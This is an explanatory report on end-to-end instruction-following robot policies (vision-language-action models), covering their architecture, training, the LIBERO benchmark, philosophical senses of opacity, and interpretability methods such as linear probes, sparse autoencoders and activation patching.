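# End-to-end robot policies that follow instructions: why they are hard to inspect, and whether transparency costs performance

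## What an end-to-end instruction-following policy is

In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes into its next action. Engineers train an end-to-end policy as a single system that turns sensor readings into motor commands, with no hand-defined step in between. Some also take an instruction in ordinary language, so one network can do many tasks. Most current examples are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, researchers take a neural network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot movements.

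A simple example shows how this differs from older practice. A robot arm is at a table with a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle and a stove, and its instruction is "put the bowl on the plate".

The older way of doing this is a modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs for perception, planning and control. A detector finds the bowl and the plate in the camera image. Another program uses depth measurements to compute the bowl's position in metres from the base of the arm. A grasp planner chooses a point on the rim and an angle for the gripper, and a motion planner computes a joint path that avoids the bottle. Each program passes the next a quantity that an engineer defined beforehand: a box in the image, three coordinates, a gripper pose, a list of joint angles. These quantities are the interfaces between the programs, and anyone can print them out while the robot is running.

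A VLA has no such chain. It takes the latest camera images, the current joint angles and the instruction, and outputs a short run of arm movements, often about a second's worth. The robot carries them out, and the network runs again on new images. This repeats until the robot succeeds, fails or reaches a time limit, and one such attempt at the task is called an episode. The software never has to produce a bowl position in metres. If the network computes something similar, it is somewhere in the activations, which are the numbers the network calculates internally for a given input, and these have no labels.

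Very little conventional software may remain between the network and the motors. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot from the company Physical Intelligence whose network sets target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and velocities for the wheeled base, 50 times a second. Simple feedback controllers drive the motors towards those targets, with no separate trajectory planner or collision check.

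### The parts of a VLA

The camera images go first to a vision encoder, which cuts each image into small patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers summarising what the patch shows. OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights), uses an encoder that produces 256 vectors per camera view (Kim, Finn and Liang, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025).

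These vectors enter the language backbone together with the words of the instruction. The backbone is a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. In each layer, an operation called attention lets vectors exchange information, so the vector for the word "bowl" can interact with the vectors for the patches showing a bowl. Pretraining on captioned pictures and questions about images tunes the backbone for this before it controls any robot.

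Many VLAs then add an action expert, a smaller network with its own weights that generates the motor commands. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares two such models. In π0.5, the vision encoder has 400 million parameters, the backbone 2.6 billion and the action expert 300 million, and the expert attends to the backbone's activations block by block. GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots that NVIDIA (2026) released in April, has an action module of 32 layers, which alternate between attending to the backbone's output and attending to the movement being generated. By default, the module attends to the words of the instruction only at every fourth layer. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that neither model has a dedicated component for matching words to objects. The action expert gets all its information about the scene and the instruction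 through the backbone's vectors.

The output is usually an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that the robot executes before the network plans again. *π0* (2024), which introduced the action expert that π0.5 inherited, uses chunks of 50 steps. Kim and colleagues use 25 steps on a two-armed robot that takes 25 commands a second, so each chunk covers one second of motion.

### How the network produces a movement

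A language model can only output tokens, the units of text in its vocabulary, so the simplest approach is to write movements as text. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind work that coined the term "vision-language-action model", divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and wrote every action as a row of eight integers. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". In the RT-2 format, the first number is a flag for ending the episode, the next three shift the gripper along three axes, the next three rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. Anyone can decode the row, but it doesn't show why the network produced that movement.

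Generating numbers one after another is slow. OpenVLA needs seven tokens for a single time step, and Kim and colleagues found that producing them took 0.33 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. That is far too slow for a robot that needs 25 or 50 commands a second. Binning the numbers also loses fine detail.

Flow matching avoids both problems. The action expert starts from random noise of the same shape as an action chunk and turns it into a movement over several steps. During training, software takes a demonstrated chunk x₁ and a random one x₀, and mixes them:

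xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture xₜ, the value of t and the backbone's vectors, and predicts the difference x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. Training penalises the squared error of that prediction. For example, one number in the chunk might be the elbow command, with a noise value of 0.8 and a demonstrated value of −0.2. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.3 and the correct prediction is −1.0. When the robot is working, there is no demonstrated value, so the policy starts from noise and follows the network's predicted direction. π0.5 takes ten steps, so a perfect prediction in this example would move the number by −0.1 each time, from 0.8 down to −0.2. The stages in between are noisier versions of the same movement, not a plan that a person could read.

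*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the actions the robot has just executed, rather than from noise, and learns to transform them into the next chunk. A policy can also do without this generation step. Kim and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's token output with a small network that computes the whole chunk in one pass, and trained it to minimise the absolute difference from the demonstrated values. In their tests, this did about as well as diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, and trained faster. They call the resulting recipe OpenVLA-OFT.

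### Training on human demonstrations

Most of these models learn mainly by imitation. A person operates the robot remotely through a task while software records the images, the joint positions and the commands. Training then adjusts the weights so that the recorded movement becomes more probable given what the cameras showed and what the instruction was. Black and colleagues state the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is to maximise

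E[log πθ(a | o, ℓ)],

where πθ is the policy with weights θ, a is the demonstrated action chunk, o the observation, ℓ the instruction, and E the average over the recorded data.

Apart from the weights, that expression contains only inputs and motor commands. Two networks that output the same movements therefore get the same score, even if one computes the bowl's position in a recognisable form and the other relies on colours and edges that happened to correlate with success in the recordings. The objective neither rewards nor rules out readable intermediate representations.

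In a tutorial for GR00T, NVIDIA collects 400 simulated demonstrations of a humanoid moving an apple to a plate. Each recording contains joint positions, commands and head-camera video, and all 400 share the instruction "move the apple to the plate". The dataset mapping has no field for the apple's coordinates or for the operator's reason for approaching from the left.

Some developers add other training targets. For π0.5, people labelled the robot recordings with short descriptions of each subtask and boxes around the relevant objects, and the model learns to predict both. Its training data include about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in around 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first training phase come from other sources, such as other types of robot and captioned web images. GR00T N1.7 draws on 20,854 hours of video that people recorded from their own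 point of view, with tracking of their hands. *π\*0.6* (2025) presents a VLA that succeeds π0.5 and learns from the robot's own experience as well as by imitation.

### From pixels-to-torques to the models of 2026

Learned control from camera images is older than robots that take instructions. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained a seven-layer network with 92,000 parameters to turn images directly into joint torques for a PR2 research robot. The robot screwed caps onto bottles, hung a coat hanger on a rack and fitted the claw of a toy hammer under a nail. Each policy learned only one task, so it took no instructions. The vision layers were first trained to predict where objects were, so their function was initially interpretable, but end-to-end training could then change them in any way that improved control.

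Household instructions were harder, and for some years modular systems led. The standard test was *ALFRED* (2019), a simulated benchmark with tasks such as putting a heated apple on the counter. The first end-to-end model had a low overall success rate on it. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the leading methods by then built maps of the rooms, and some combined these with symbolic planners and modular policies.

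*FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) is a clear example of the modular approach. One module sorts the instruction into one of seven task types and fills in a template, so that a request to clean a cup becomes a list of steps involving the cup, the sink and the tap. Another builds an overhead map of the room, a grid of 240 by 240 cells, each five centimetres wide and marked with the objects seen there. Until the target is found, a third module proposes where to search, updating its proposal every 25 steps. A fixed algorithm controls the walking and the handling of objects. FILM completed 24.46 per cent of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, about eight points more than the best earlier system. The paper also claims that the structured map and step list make the reasons for a failure transparent.

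Lee recounts that Google's PaLM-E, a large pretrained model announced in March 2023, could look at a scene and produce commands like "move the blue block to the left", which a smaller model on the robot translated into motion. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to give the motor commands itself, using web data and demonstrations that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 matched its predecessor RT-1 on familiar tasks and roughly doubled the success rate of the next-best systems with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. Brohan and colleagues state that RT-2 gained no new physical skills and that its motions stayed within those in the demonstrations. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran in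 a data centre and produced one to three commands a second.

Later models are smaller and much faster. OpenVLA-OFT produces actions 26 times as fast as the original OpenVLA. GR00T N1.7 has three billion parameters and a licence that allows commercial use, so outside researchers can examine its internals as well as run it. π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time.

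### The range of designs

Several kinds of policy fall between a pipeline like FILM and a single network like RT-2, and the terms for them can mislead. Researchers often describe a VLA with an action expert as modular. *GR00T N1* (2025), for instance, presents a reasoning module and an action module inside one learning framework. But the vectors passed between these modules get their meaning from training, whereas an engineer defined the meaning of the map that FILM passes. "End-to-end" is also used loosely. The training of π0.6, the base model for π\*0.6, stops the action expert's errors from altering the rest of the network, and NVIDIA's apple tutorial leaves the language model frozen. This report still counts both as end-to-end because nobody has defined what the vectors in the middle stand for.

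Some single networks also write text before they act. Brohan and colleagues trained a variant of RT-2 to write a short plan before the numbers that specify the movement, so that "I'm hungry" led to "pick rxbar chocolate" and then to a movement. π0.5 normally works this way. Given "put away the dishes", it first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then works from the images and the subtask, without the original instruction. The subtask is readable but coarse, and the network still turns "pick up the plate" into joint angles internally.

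World-action models, a group that grew quickly in 2026, predict future images or states together with actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) defines one as a policy that, while running, couples action generation with a prediction of what the robot will observe. According to *AffordanceWAM* (2026), earlier systems used one network to generate a video and another to produce the robot's movements. Its own model generates future camera images, actions and heat maps of where the robot will touch things within one framework. For the bowl task, a person could look at a predicted picture of the bowl arriving on the plate. In some world-action models, though, the prediction stays latent, which leaves no picture to inspect. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists grounding in the robot's actions as one requirement for making the predictions useful.

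Unlike end-to-end policies, program-writing agents produce something readable between the instruction and the robot's motion. In Code as Policies, a 2023 system discussed in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes Python code that controls the robot by calling perception functions, doing some geometry and calling motion functions. For the bowl, the program might ask for the bowl's outline, compute a point on the rim, and close the gripper there. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between policies stored in weights and skills stored as code as the main division in the field. Other agents write no program and call one function at a time. SayCan scores a fixed list of skills, executes the best one, then chooses again. In Harness VLA, a language model issues a structured call at each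 turn, and one of the tools it can call is a complete VLA. An agent's steps can therefore be readable even when an end-to-end policy performs the actual grasp.

### LIBERO, the common test bench

Much of the evidence about VLAs comes from one simulated benchmark, LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, originally built it to study whether a robot that learns tasks in sequence forgets the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by people steering the simulated arm. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) lists "put the bowl on the plate" among the ten tasks in the set called LIBERO-Goal.

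VLA researchers mostly use four sets of ten tasks from LIBERO. In LIBERO-Spatial the robot always has to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its location. LIBERO-Object changes which object the robot must pick up and place. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and changes only what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-Long has tasks with more steps. Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the same tasks they test it on. Under those conditions, Kim and colleagues report an average success rate of 97.1 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 94.2 per cent for π0 and 76.5 per cent for OpenVLA with its original fine-tuning recipe.

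The simulator tests for success by checking logical conditions on its own state, such as On(bowl, plate), and the episode ends once all of them hold. This makes scoring easy and consistent across laboratories. However, the simulator checks only where the bowl ended up, not how the arm got it there or whether the words of the instruction affected the movement.

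## What it means to call such a policy opaque

Anyone can download OpenVLA and read all seven billion of its weights. With the camera images and instruction from an episode, they can also recompute every activation and the movement the robot made. Researchers still call such policies black boxes. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the term for most VLAs and says that a robot that cannot explain its decisions is harder to debug and trust. A useful definition of "opaque" must therefore apply even when every weight and activation is available.

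### Unreadable models and withheld records

A policy can be opaque without being secret. OpenVLA, for example, is public but too complicated for people to understand. *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scores, distinguishes opacity due to corporate or state secrecy, to a reader's lack of technical training, and to machine learning itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, similarly separates models too complicated for anyone to understand from models that a company owns and keeps secret. Rudin's example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict re-offending. Its formula is a trade secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the vendor released it.

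A robot company can add secrecy to a policy that is already unreadable by keeping the weights private and refusing to hand over the camera footage and motor commands from an accident. A court can order the company to release all of that, but the weights will still be unreadable. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) argues for this reason that the best way to make a system transparent depends on where its opacity comes from. Secrecy can also make a readable system opaque, since an injured person who cannot get the logs of even a perfectly readable modular pipeline learns no more from it than from a VLA.

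Even with everything released, a person could not practically work through the calculation by hand. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that this could take more than a lifetime for a long program. OpenVLA needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 220 years for a single token. Creel also argues that even someone who had traced every neuron's response would not know why the network gave its answer, or how much each neuron contributed to it.

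*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it always arrives at the same solution. Lipton contrasts these with post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a decision without necessarily revealing how the model reached it.

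Most of these terms don't distinguish a VLA from a pipeline. Nobody simulates a motion planner's search by hand, and a pipeline that uses a neural network as its detector also lacks algorithmic transparency. Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The two designs do differ in decomposability, although the pipeline meets only a loose version of that standard. People can interpret the values that pass between its modules, but its individual parameters may have no clear meaning.

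### Four senses of opacity

People who call a VLA opaque may mean any of four things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The sense of "opaque" that matters most when a robot fails is the lack of an interface where someone could check the policy's intermediate values. In a pipeline, the bowl's position is a number with a unit and a reference point, so someone can check it with a tape measure. The 300th coordinate of a vector in a VLA's backbone has neither, and no measurement in the kitchen could show that it should have been 0.7 instead of 0.4.

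Opacity can also come from the way a network stores what it computes. Ideally each neuron would respond to one thing, such as a bowl or a closing gripper. In practice many neurons respond to unrelated mixtures. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain this by superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They treat a feature as a direction, so that an activation vector is a weighted sum

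a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. In one experiment they trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

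A made-up example shows why this makes the numbers hard to interpret. Suppose the five directions, 72 degrees apart, represent a bowl, a plate, a bottle, a stove and a drawer, with the bowl pointing along the first axis. A bowl at strength 1 gives the vector (1, 0). But a plate and a drawer together, each at strength 1.62, also give (1, 0), because their sideways parts cancel. The first coordinate goes up with the bowl, the plate and the drawer and down with the bottle and the stove, so it doesn't represent any single object. The network can still treat (1, 0) as a bowl with few errors, as long as plates and drawers rarely appear together.

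Real networks have room for many more features than neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension n, even though only n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the useful range as one where features far outnumber neurons, but the number of active features is far smaller than the number of neurons. In that range, the network cannot give each feature its own neuron.

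In parts of a transformer, the individual coordinates of an activation vector have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying these vectors by an invertible matrix, then undoing the change in the weights that follow, gives a model that behaves identically but has different activations. Two copies of a VLA could therefore make exactly the same movements from quite different activations.

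In 2022, Elhage and colleagues said it was uncertain how much of this carries over to large networks. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) apply the same account to VLAs in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. In the layers they describe, almost every coordinate is non-zero at almost every step, no single coordinate has a meaning a person could name, and a quantity such as the gripper's action is spread over several coordinates.

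The policy's output is also opaque, because seven joint values specify where the arm should go but not why. If the arm moves forward three centimetres, it could be heading for the bowl or for the plate behind it. Lipton compares a bare prediction to an adviser who, asked where a student should submit a paper, names one conference without giving a reason. The advice may be good, but the student can't combine it with anything she already knows. Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues observe in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* that a robot's actions tend to stay opaque until the robot carries them out, which gives a person standing next to it little warning. They trained a model to produce a sentence about its next step along with the action, but they warn that generated reasoning can be wrong.

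Policies that output only movements are also harder for researchers to study. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven properties of language models that the usual tools for studying them depend on. One is a verifiable target token, a next piece of text that researchers can check. A robot policy often has no single right movement to check against, because an arm can reach a bowl along many equally good paths. According to the paper, a vision-language-action model (VLA) lacks two to six of the seven properties, depending on its design, and the tools still produce plausible numbers that no longer mean the same thing.

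Finally, the behaviour unfolds over time. At 50 commands a second, ten minutes of tidying a kitchen takes 30,000 commands, and each one changes what the cameras see next. If every one-second chunk leaves the gripper one millimetre further off course and the policy fails to correct it, the gripper is 4 cm off after 40 seconds, although no single chunk contains a noticeable error. Ahmed and colleagues cite this build-up of small errors as a reason VLAs fail even under conditions like those in training. Errors build up in a pipeline too, but if it logs a fresh position estimate at each step, an engineer can look for when the drift began.

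Creel uses the term "run transparency" for knowledge of what a program did on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. For a VLA, this requires more than saved video. To replay one decision of π0.5 exactly, an engineer also needs the random numbers that the action expert started from.

### The opacity argument

Robotics papers tend to state the case against end-to-end policies in a sentence. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, write that when a VLA-driven robot fails there is no principled way to understand why, apart from watching it, whereas engineers can inspect the kinematics and control models of a traditional robot. (Kinematics is the geometry that links joint angles to the position of the hand.) Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, likewise judge that methods for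 interpreting VLAs fall far short of what classical pipelines offer. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To inspect a decision is to find an intermediate value that has a known correct answer, and to compare the two.
2. A modular pipeline exposes such values by design.
3. An end-to-end policy does not.
4. Therefore nobody can locate an end-to-end policy's errors by inspection.

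The argument is most persuasive in an example like this one, which uses invented numbers. A bowl with a radius of 7 cm stands on a table, its centre 50 cm in front of the robot's base. To pick it up by the near rim, the gripper should close 43 cm from the base, but it closes at 39 cm and misses the bowl.

| Distance from the base | Correct value | Pipeline log, position estimate wrong | Pipeline log, grasp planner wrong | VLA log, whatever the cause |
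|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the bowl | 50 cm | 46 cm | 50 cm | no entry |
| Chosen grasp point | 43 cm | 39 cm | 39 cm | no entry |
| Gripper when it closed | 43 cm | 39 cm | 39 cm | 39 cm |

If the position estimate was wrong, the pipeline's log shows the bowl at 46 cm and a grasp point 7 cm nearer to the robot, which would have been right for a bowl at that distance. The engineer then repairs the detector or the depth camera. If the planner was wrong, the log shows the bowl correctly at 50 cm but a grasp point 11 cm in front of its centre, where there is no rim, so the engineer works on the planner instead.

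The VLA's log contains the images, the instruction, the joint angles and the commands. The engineer can work out from the commands and the arm's geometry that the gripper closed at 39 cm, but that was already plain from watching. The log looks the same whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or had the position right but closed the gripper too early.

A policy can also fail because it repeats a stored movement, and the table has no column for this. Grant and colleagues describe a VLA that puts a can of soup in a basket, as its demonstrations taught it to, but puts the soup on the floor after someone moves the basket 5 cm to the left. They attribute this to a stored movement tied to fixed coordinates. If the same thing happened with the bowl, the policy was hardly using the bowl's position, so neither "perception failed" nor "planning failed" is the right diagnosis.

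### How well the premises hold

Inspection, as defined here, is narrower than what people usually mean by understanding a decision. In the first pipeline log, the engineer learns that the detector was off by 4 cm but not whether glare or a bad depth reading caused the error. Creel raises a similar objection to the view of two other philosophers, Lenhard and Winsberg, who held that people understand a climate model when they can tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. Creel's counterexample is a political model in which a strong economy predicts that the governing party will win re-election. People can trace that prediction to one component, but the causes remain unexplained.

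A value can also be worth reading when it has no known correct answer. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities to classify the photograph. The similarity scores have no known correct values, but a person could see that the classifier had matched a wing to a head. So the premise is too strict as a definition of inspection in general, but about right for finding out which part to repair.

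An engineer can inspect a pipeline at the boundaries between its modules, even though those modules are often neural networks themselves. For example, the engineer can check a detector's output with a tape measure and retrain the detector without touching the planner. Inspection is more limited inside a module, because a modern detector can be as unreadable as a VLA's backbone.

A more serious problem is that an interface can be readable but misleading. Creel discusses climate models whose builders patch sub-models together with kludges, local fixes that have no theoretical justification, until nobody fully understands the whole. The same could easily happen to a robot. Suppose a badly calibrated camera places every object 2 cm too near, and someone compensates by adding 2 cm to every grasp. The robot works, but the logged position is wrong on every successful run, so an engineer who inspects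 the log after an unrelated failure will blame the camera. Modules can also fail in combination even when each value looks acceptable by itself.

People can read a number without being able to tell that it is wrong. Creel recounts how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had not noticed. People could have read those numbers at any time, but they had nothing to compare them with. A robot pipeline makes a comparison possible, but someone still has to do it, and that requires the true positions of the objects. A simulator supplies these, but in someone's home an investigator has to reconstruct them from footage, if there is any.

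Even a misleading interface is useful because it shows the value that the next module used. If the log records the bowl at 46 cm, the grasp planner used 46 cm. The engineer can change this to 50 cm, rerun the planner and see whether the grasp comes out right.

The bowl's position is hard to inspect in an end-to-end policy, but some other information is easier to check. If π0.5 writes the subtask "pick up the plate" when the user asked for the bowl, anyone can see the mistake. Anyone can also spot a wrong picture from a world-action model that predicts images. These outputs expose a few values that people can check, but they are too coarse to explain a 4 cm error.

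The premises support only a weaker conclusion: nobody can locate the error by reading the policy's outputs, and finding it takes experiments on the network, whose results also need checking. A policy that exposes no position by design may still compute one, and researchers may be able to find it. Ahmed and colleagues study almost exactly the case of the bowl. Their monitor checks the activations for two patterns, one associated with the gripper being about to close and one with it being near the bowl. If it finds the first without the second, it reports an early closing decision instead of a misjudged position.

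### People are opaque too

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard in demands for transparency. They argue that human decisions are full of hidden processes, and that people accept explanations in terms of beliefs and aims without asking how the brain is wired, so they should ask for the same sort of explanation from machines. Lipton agrees with this description of human decisions, noting that humans are not simulatable, decomposable or algorithmically transparent, and that people may decide by one process and explain by another.

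Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI can be as transparent as a person but denies that this settles the matter. Hill argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, whereas AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and goals. The argument is general and includes no measurements, but the soup on the floor illustrates it well. A person told to put a can in a basket may fumble it, but almost nobody would miss the basket because it had moved 5 cm. Experience with human mistakes is therefore a poor guide to a VLA's mistakes, even if a person and a VLA are equally hard to look inside.

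The comparison with people is also irrelevant to the opacity argument, which compares end-to-end policies with pipelines. A pipeline's log can help an engineer decide what to repair in a broken robot, however hard people are to understand.

### Explaining a policy after the fact

If a policy has no intermediate stage that a person can read, one response is to add an explanation afterwards. Rudin opposes this for high-stakes decisions and for troubleshooting, and wants models that are interpretable by construction, with their form restricted so that people can use them or so that they respect known structure in the problem. An explanation in Rudin's sense is a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. It cannot match the original everywhere, because then it could replace the original. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per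 cent of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

Similar outputs are also weak evidence that two models work the same way. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS and depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, the simple model would predict similar scores but misrepresent how COMPAS calculates them.

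Heat maps of the image regions that influence a network's output have a different weakness. Rudin reproduces two for a photograph of a husky, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Lipton notes that such a map is valid only locally and may change a great deal when a single pixel changes. In the bowl example, a heat map would probably highlight the area around the rim, which would fit a misjudged position and an early closing equally well.

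Lipton is more willing than Rudin to use post-hoc explanations, since they can be informative and don't change the original model. But he worries about explanations optimised to satisfy an audience. He cites a game-playing program with a second network that learned to produce commentary like that of human players. Such commentary could sound plausible without describing the program's actual decisions.

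Most of Rudin's examples are tables of meaningful facts, such as prior arrests or late payments, rather than robot data. The claim that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes is strongest for such tables, and Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. The objection to explanations also applies most directly to separate models that imitate a black box. A probe, a simple model that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's activations, can mislead too, but it uses activations from the network that moves the arm. Researchers can change those activations and see whether the gripper closes somewhere else.

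## Reading and changing a policy's internal activations

To study the inside of a VLA, researchers first run the policy through hundreds of episodes and save the activations of certain layers at every step, along with the true state of the scene if a simulator supplies it. They can then search the saved activations for recognisable information, such as the position of a bowl. They can also change the activations while the policy runs and watch what the arm does. They need both kinds of experiment because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

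### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations predicts some quantity. Suppose the quantity is the bowl's distance y from the robot's base, in centimetres. For each recorded step, the researchers have the activation vector h and the true distance. The probe's estimate is

ŷ = w·h + b,

and training chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise the squared error over all the recordings, usually with a penalty on large weights:

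Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖².

If the activation vector were just (0.7, 0.4), and training gave w = (60, 20) and b = 0, the estimate would be 42 + 8 = 50 cm. The researchers then test the probe on new episodes, usually measuring R², the share of the variation in y that the probe predicts. A perfect probe has an R² of 1. To identify a category, such as which task the robot is doing, a probe computes one score per category and picks the highest.

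A high score on new episodes shows that the layer contains the information in a form that later layers could easily use, but not that they do use it. Grant and colleagues trained probes on the late layers of five VLAs and could tell different types of instruction apart with over 99 per cent accuracy. In OpenVLA-OFT, probes identified the task with at least 97.7 per cent accuracy by layer 8 of 32. Yet that model hardly needed the instruction on the LIBERO-Object tasks, where it succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes with an empty instruction, compared with 100 per cent with the correct one. A low score is also inconclusive, because the layer may hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

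Researchers can test whether the network uses the direction a probe has found by deleting that direction from the activations. With u = w/‖w‖, they replace h with h − (u·h)u, after which the probe gives the same answer for every input. Grant and colleagues did this with probes that predicted the components of the arm's movement with an R² of 0.97 to 0.98, and the robot then failed its tasks. They conclude that the network relies on those directions. That is plausible for movement commands, which the network has to compute somewhere, but under superposition, deleting one direction can also alter other features. In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, deleting the bowl's direction would also distort the vectors for the other four objects.

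### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large set, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Ahmed and colleagues use, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₘuₘ,

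where x is the activation vector, fᵢ is how active feature i is, uᵢ is that feature's direction and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, uᵢ and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The λ term penalises active features, so most of the fᵢ end up at zero. Grant and colleagues instead drop the λ term, keep the 64 most active features and set the rest to zero. Their autoencoders have four or eight times as many features as the layer has coordinates.

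When explanations fit equally well, training favours the one with the smaller penalty. In the pentagon example, a bowl at strength 1 gives the same vector as a plate and a drawer at 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the bowl and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the bowl, even for a frame that shows a plate and a drawer.

The features come without names, so a person usually looks at the moments when a feature is most active and writes down what those moments have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) inspected a random sample of 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA. They judged 95 of them interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity consistently matched an identifiable event or visual state. One π0.5 feature is active when the gripper is above the object it is about to grasp. Another is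 active while the arm carries an object and grows stronger as the object nears its destination.

A feature's name describes a correlation. Swann and colleagues found that altering many features with a clear meaning had little effect or an unpredictable one. The result of switching a feature off can be just as hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues saw no change in success for 28 to 92 per cent of the concept and task combinations they tested, depending on the model. They suggest that several features carry the same concept, so the policy can do without any one of them.

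An autoencoder can also score well on reconstruction and still lose information the policy uses. The action expert in π0.5 has 50 positions, one for each step of the action chunk. Grant and colleagues averaged the vectors at these positions, trained an autoencoder on the averages, and wrote its reconstruction back into all 50 positions while the robot was working. The autoencoder captured over 95 per cent of the variance, but mean success on LIBERO fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Averaging had already removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing, so the variance score did not reflect their loss. An autoencoder that treated each position separately kept success at 81.3 per cent.

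Averaging was about as harmful to OpenVLA-OFT as to π0.5, but it made almost no difference to SmolVLA and gave better results than separate treatment on X-VLA. Results also depend on how the activations are written back. When the researchers kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's edit, success with the averaged version on OpenVLA-OFT rose from 0 to 73.3 per cent in the one setting they compared. They have no such result for π0.5.

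### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a network with those from another. For example, a researcher might run a language model on "The capital of France is", then copy the activations at one layer into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activations encoded the country. Wulff and Cangelosi use patching to find where π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 process changes in the wording of an instruction.

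Grant and colleagues extend patching to whole episodes and call it activation injection. They record a successful episode of task A. Then, at every step t of an episode of task B, they overwrite the activations H at selected layers ℓ:

Hₜ(B, ℓ) ← Hₜ(A, ℓ).

The rest of the network runs as usual. If the robot's behaviour shifts toward task A, the copied activations were enough to cause the shift in that setting. A probe cannot establish this because it only reads activations.

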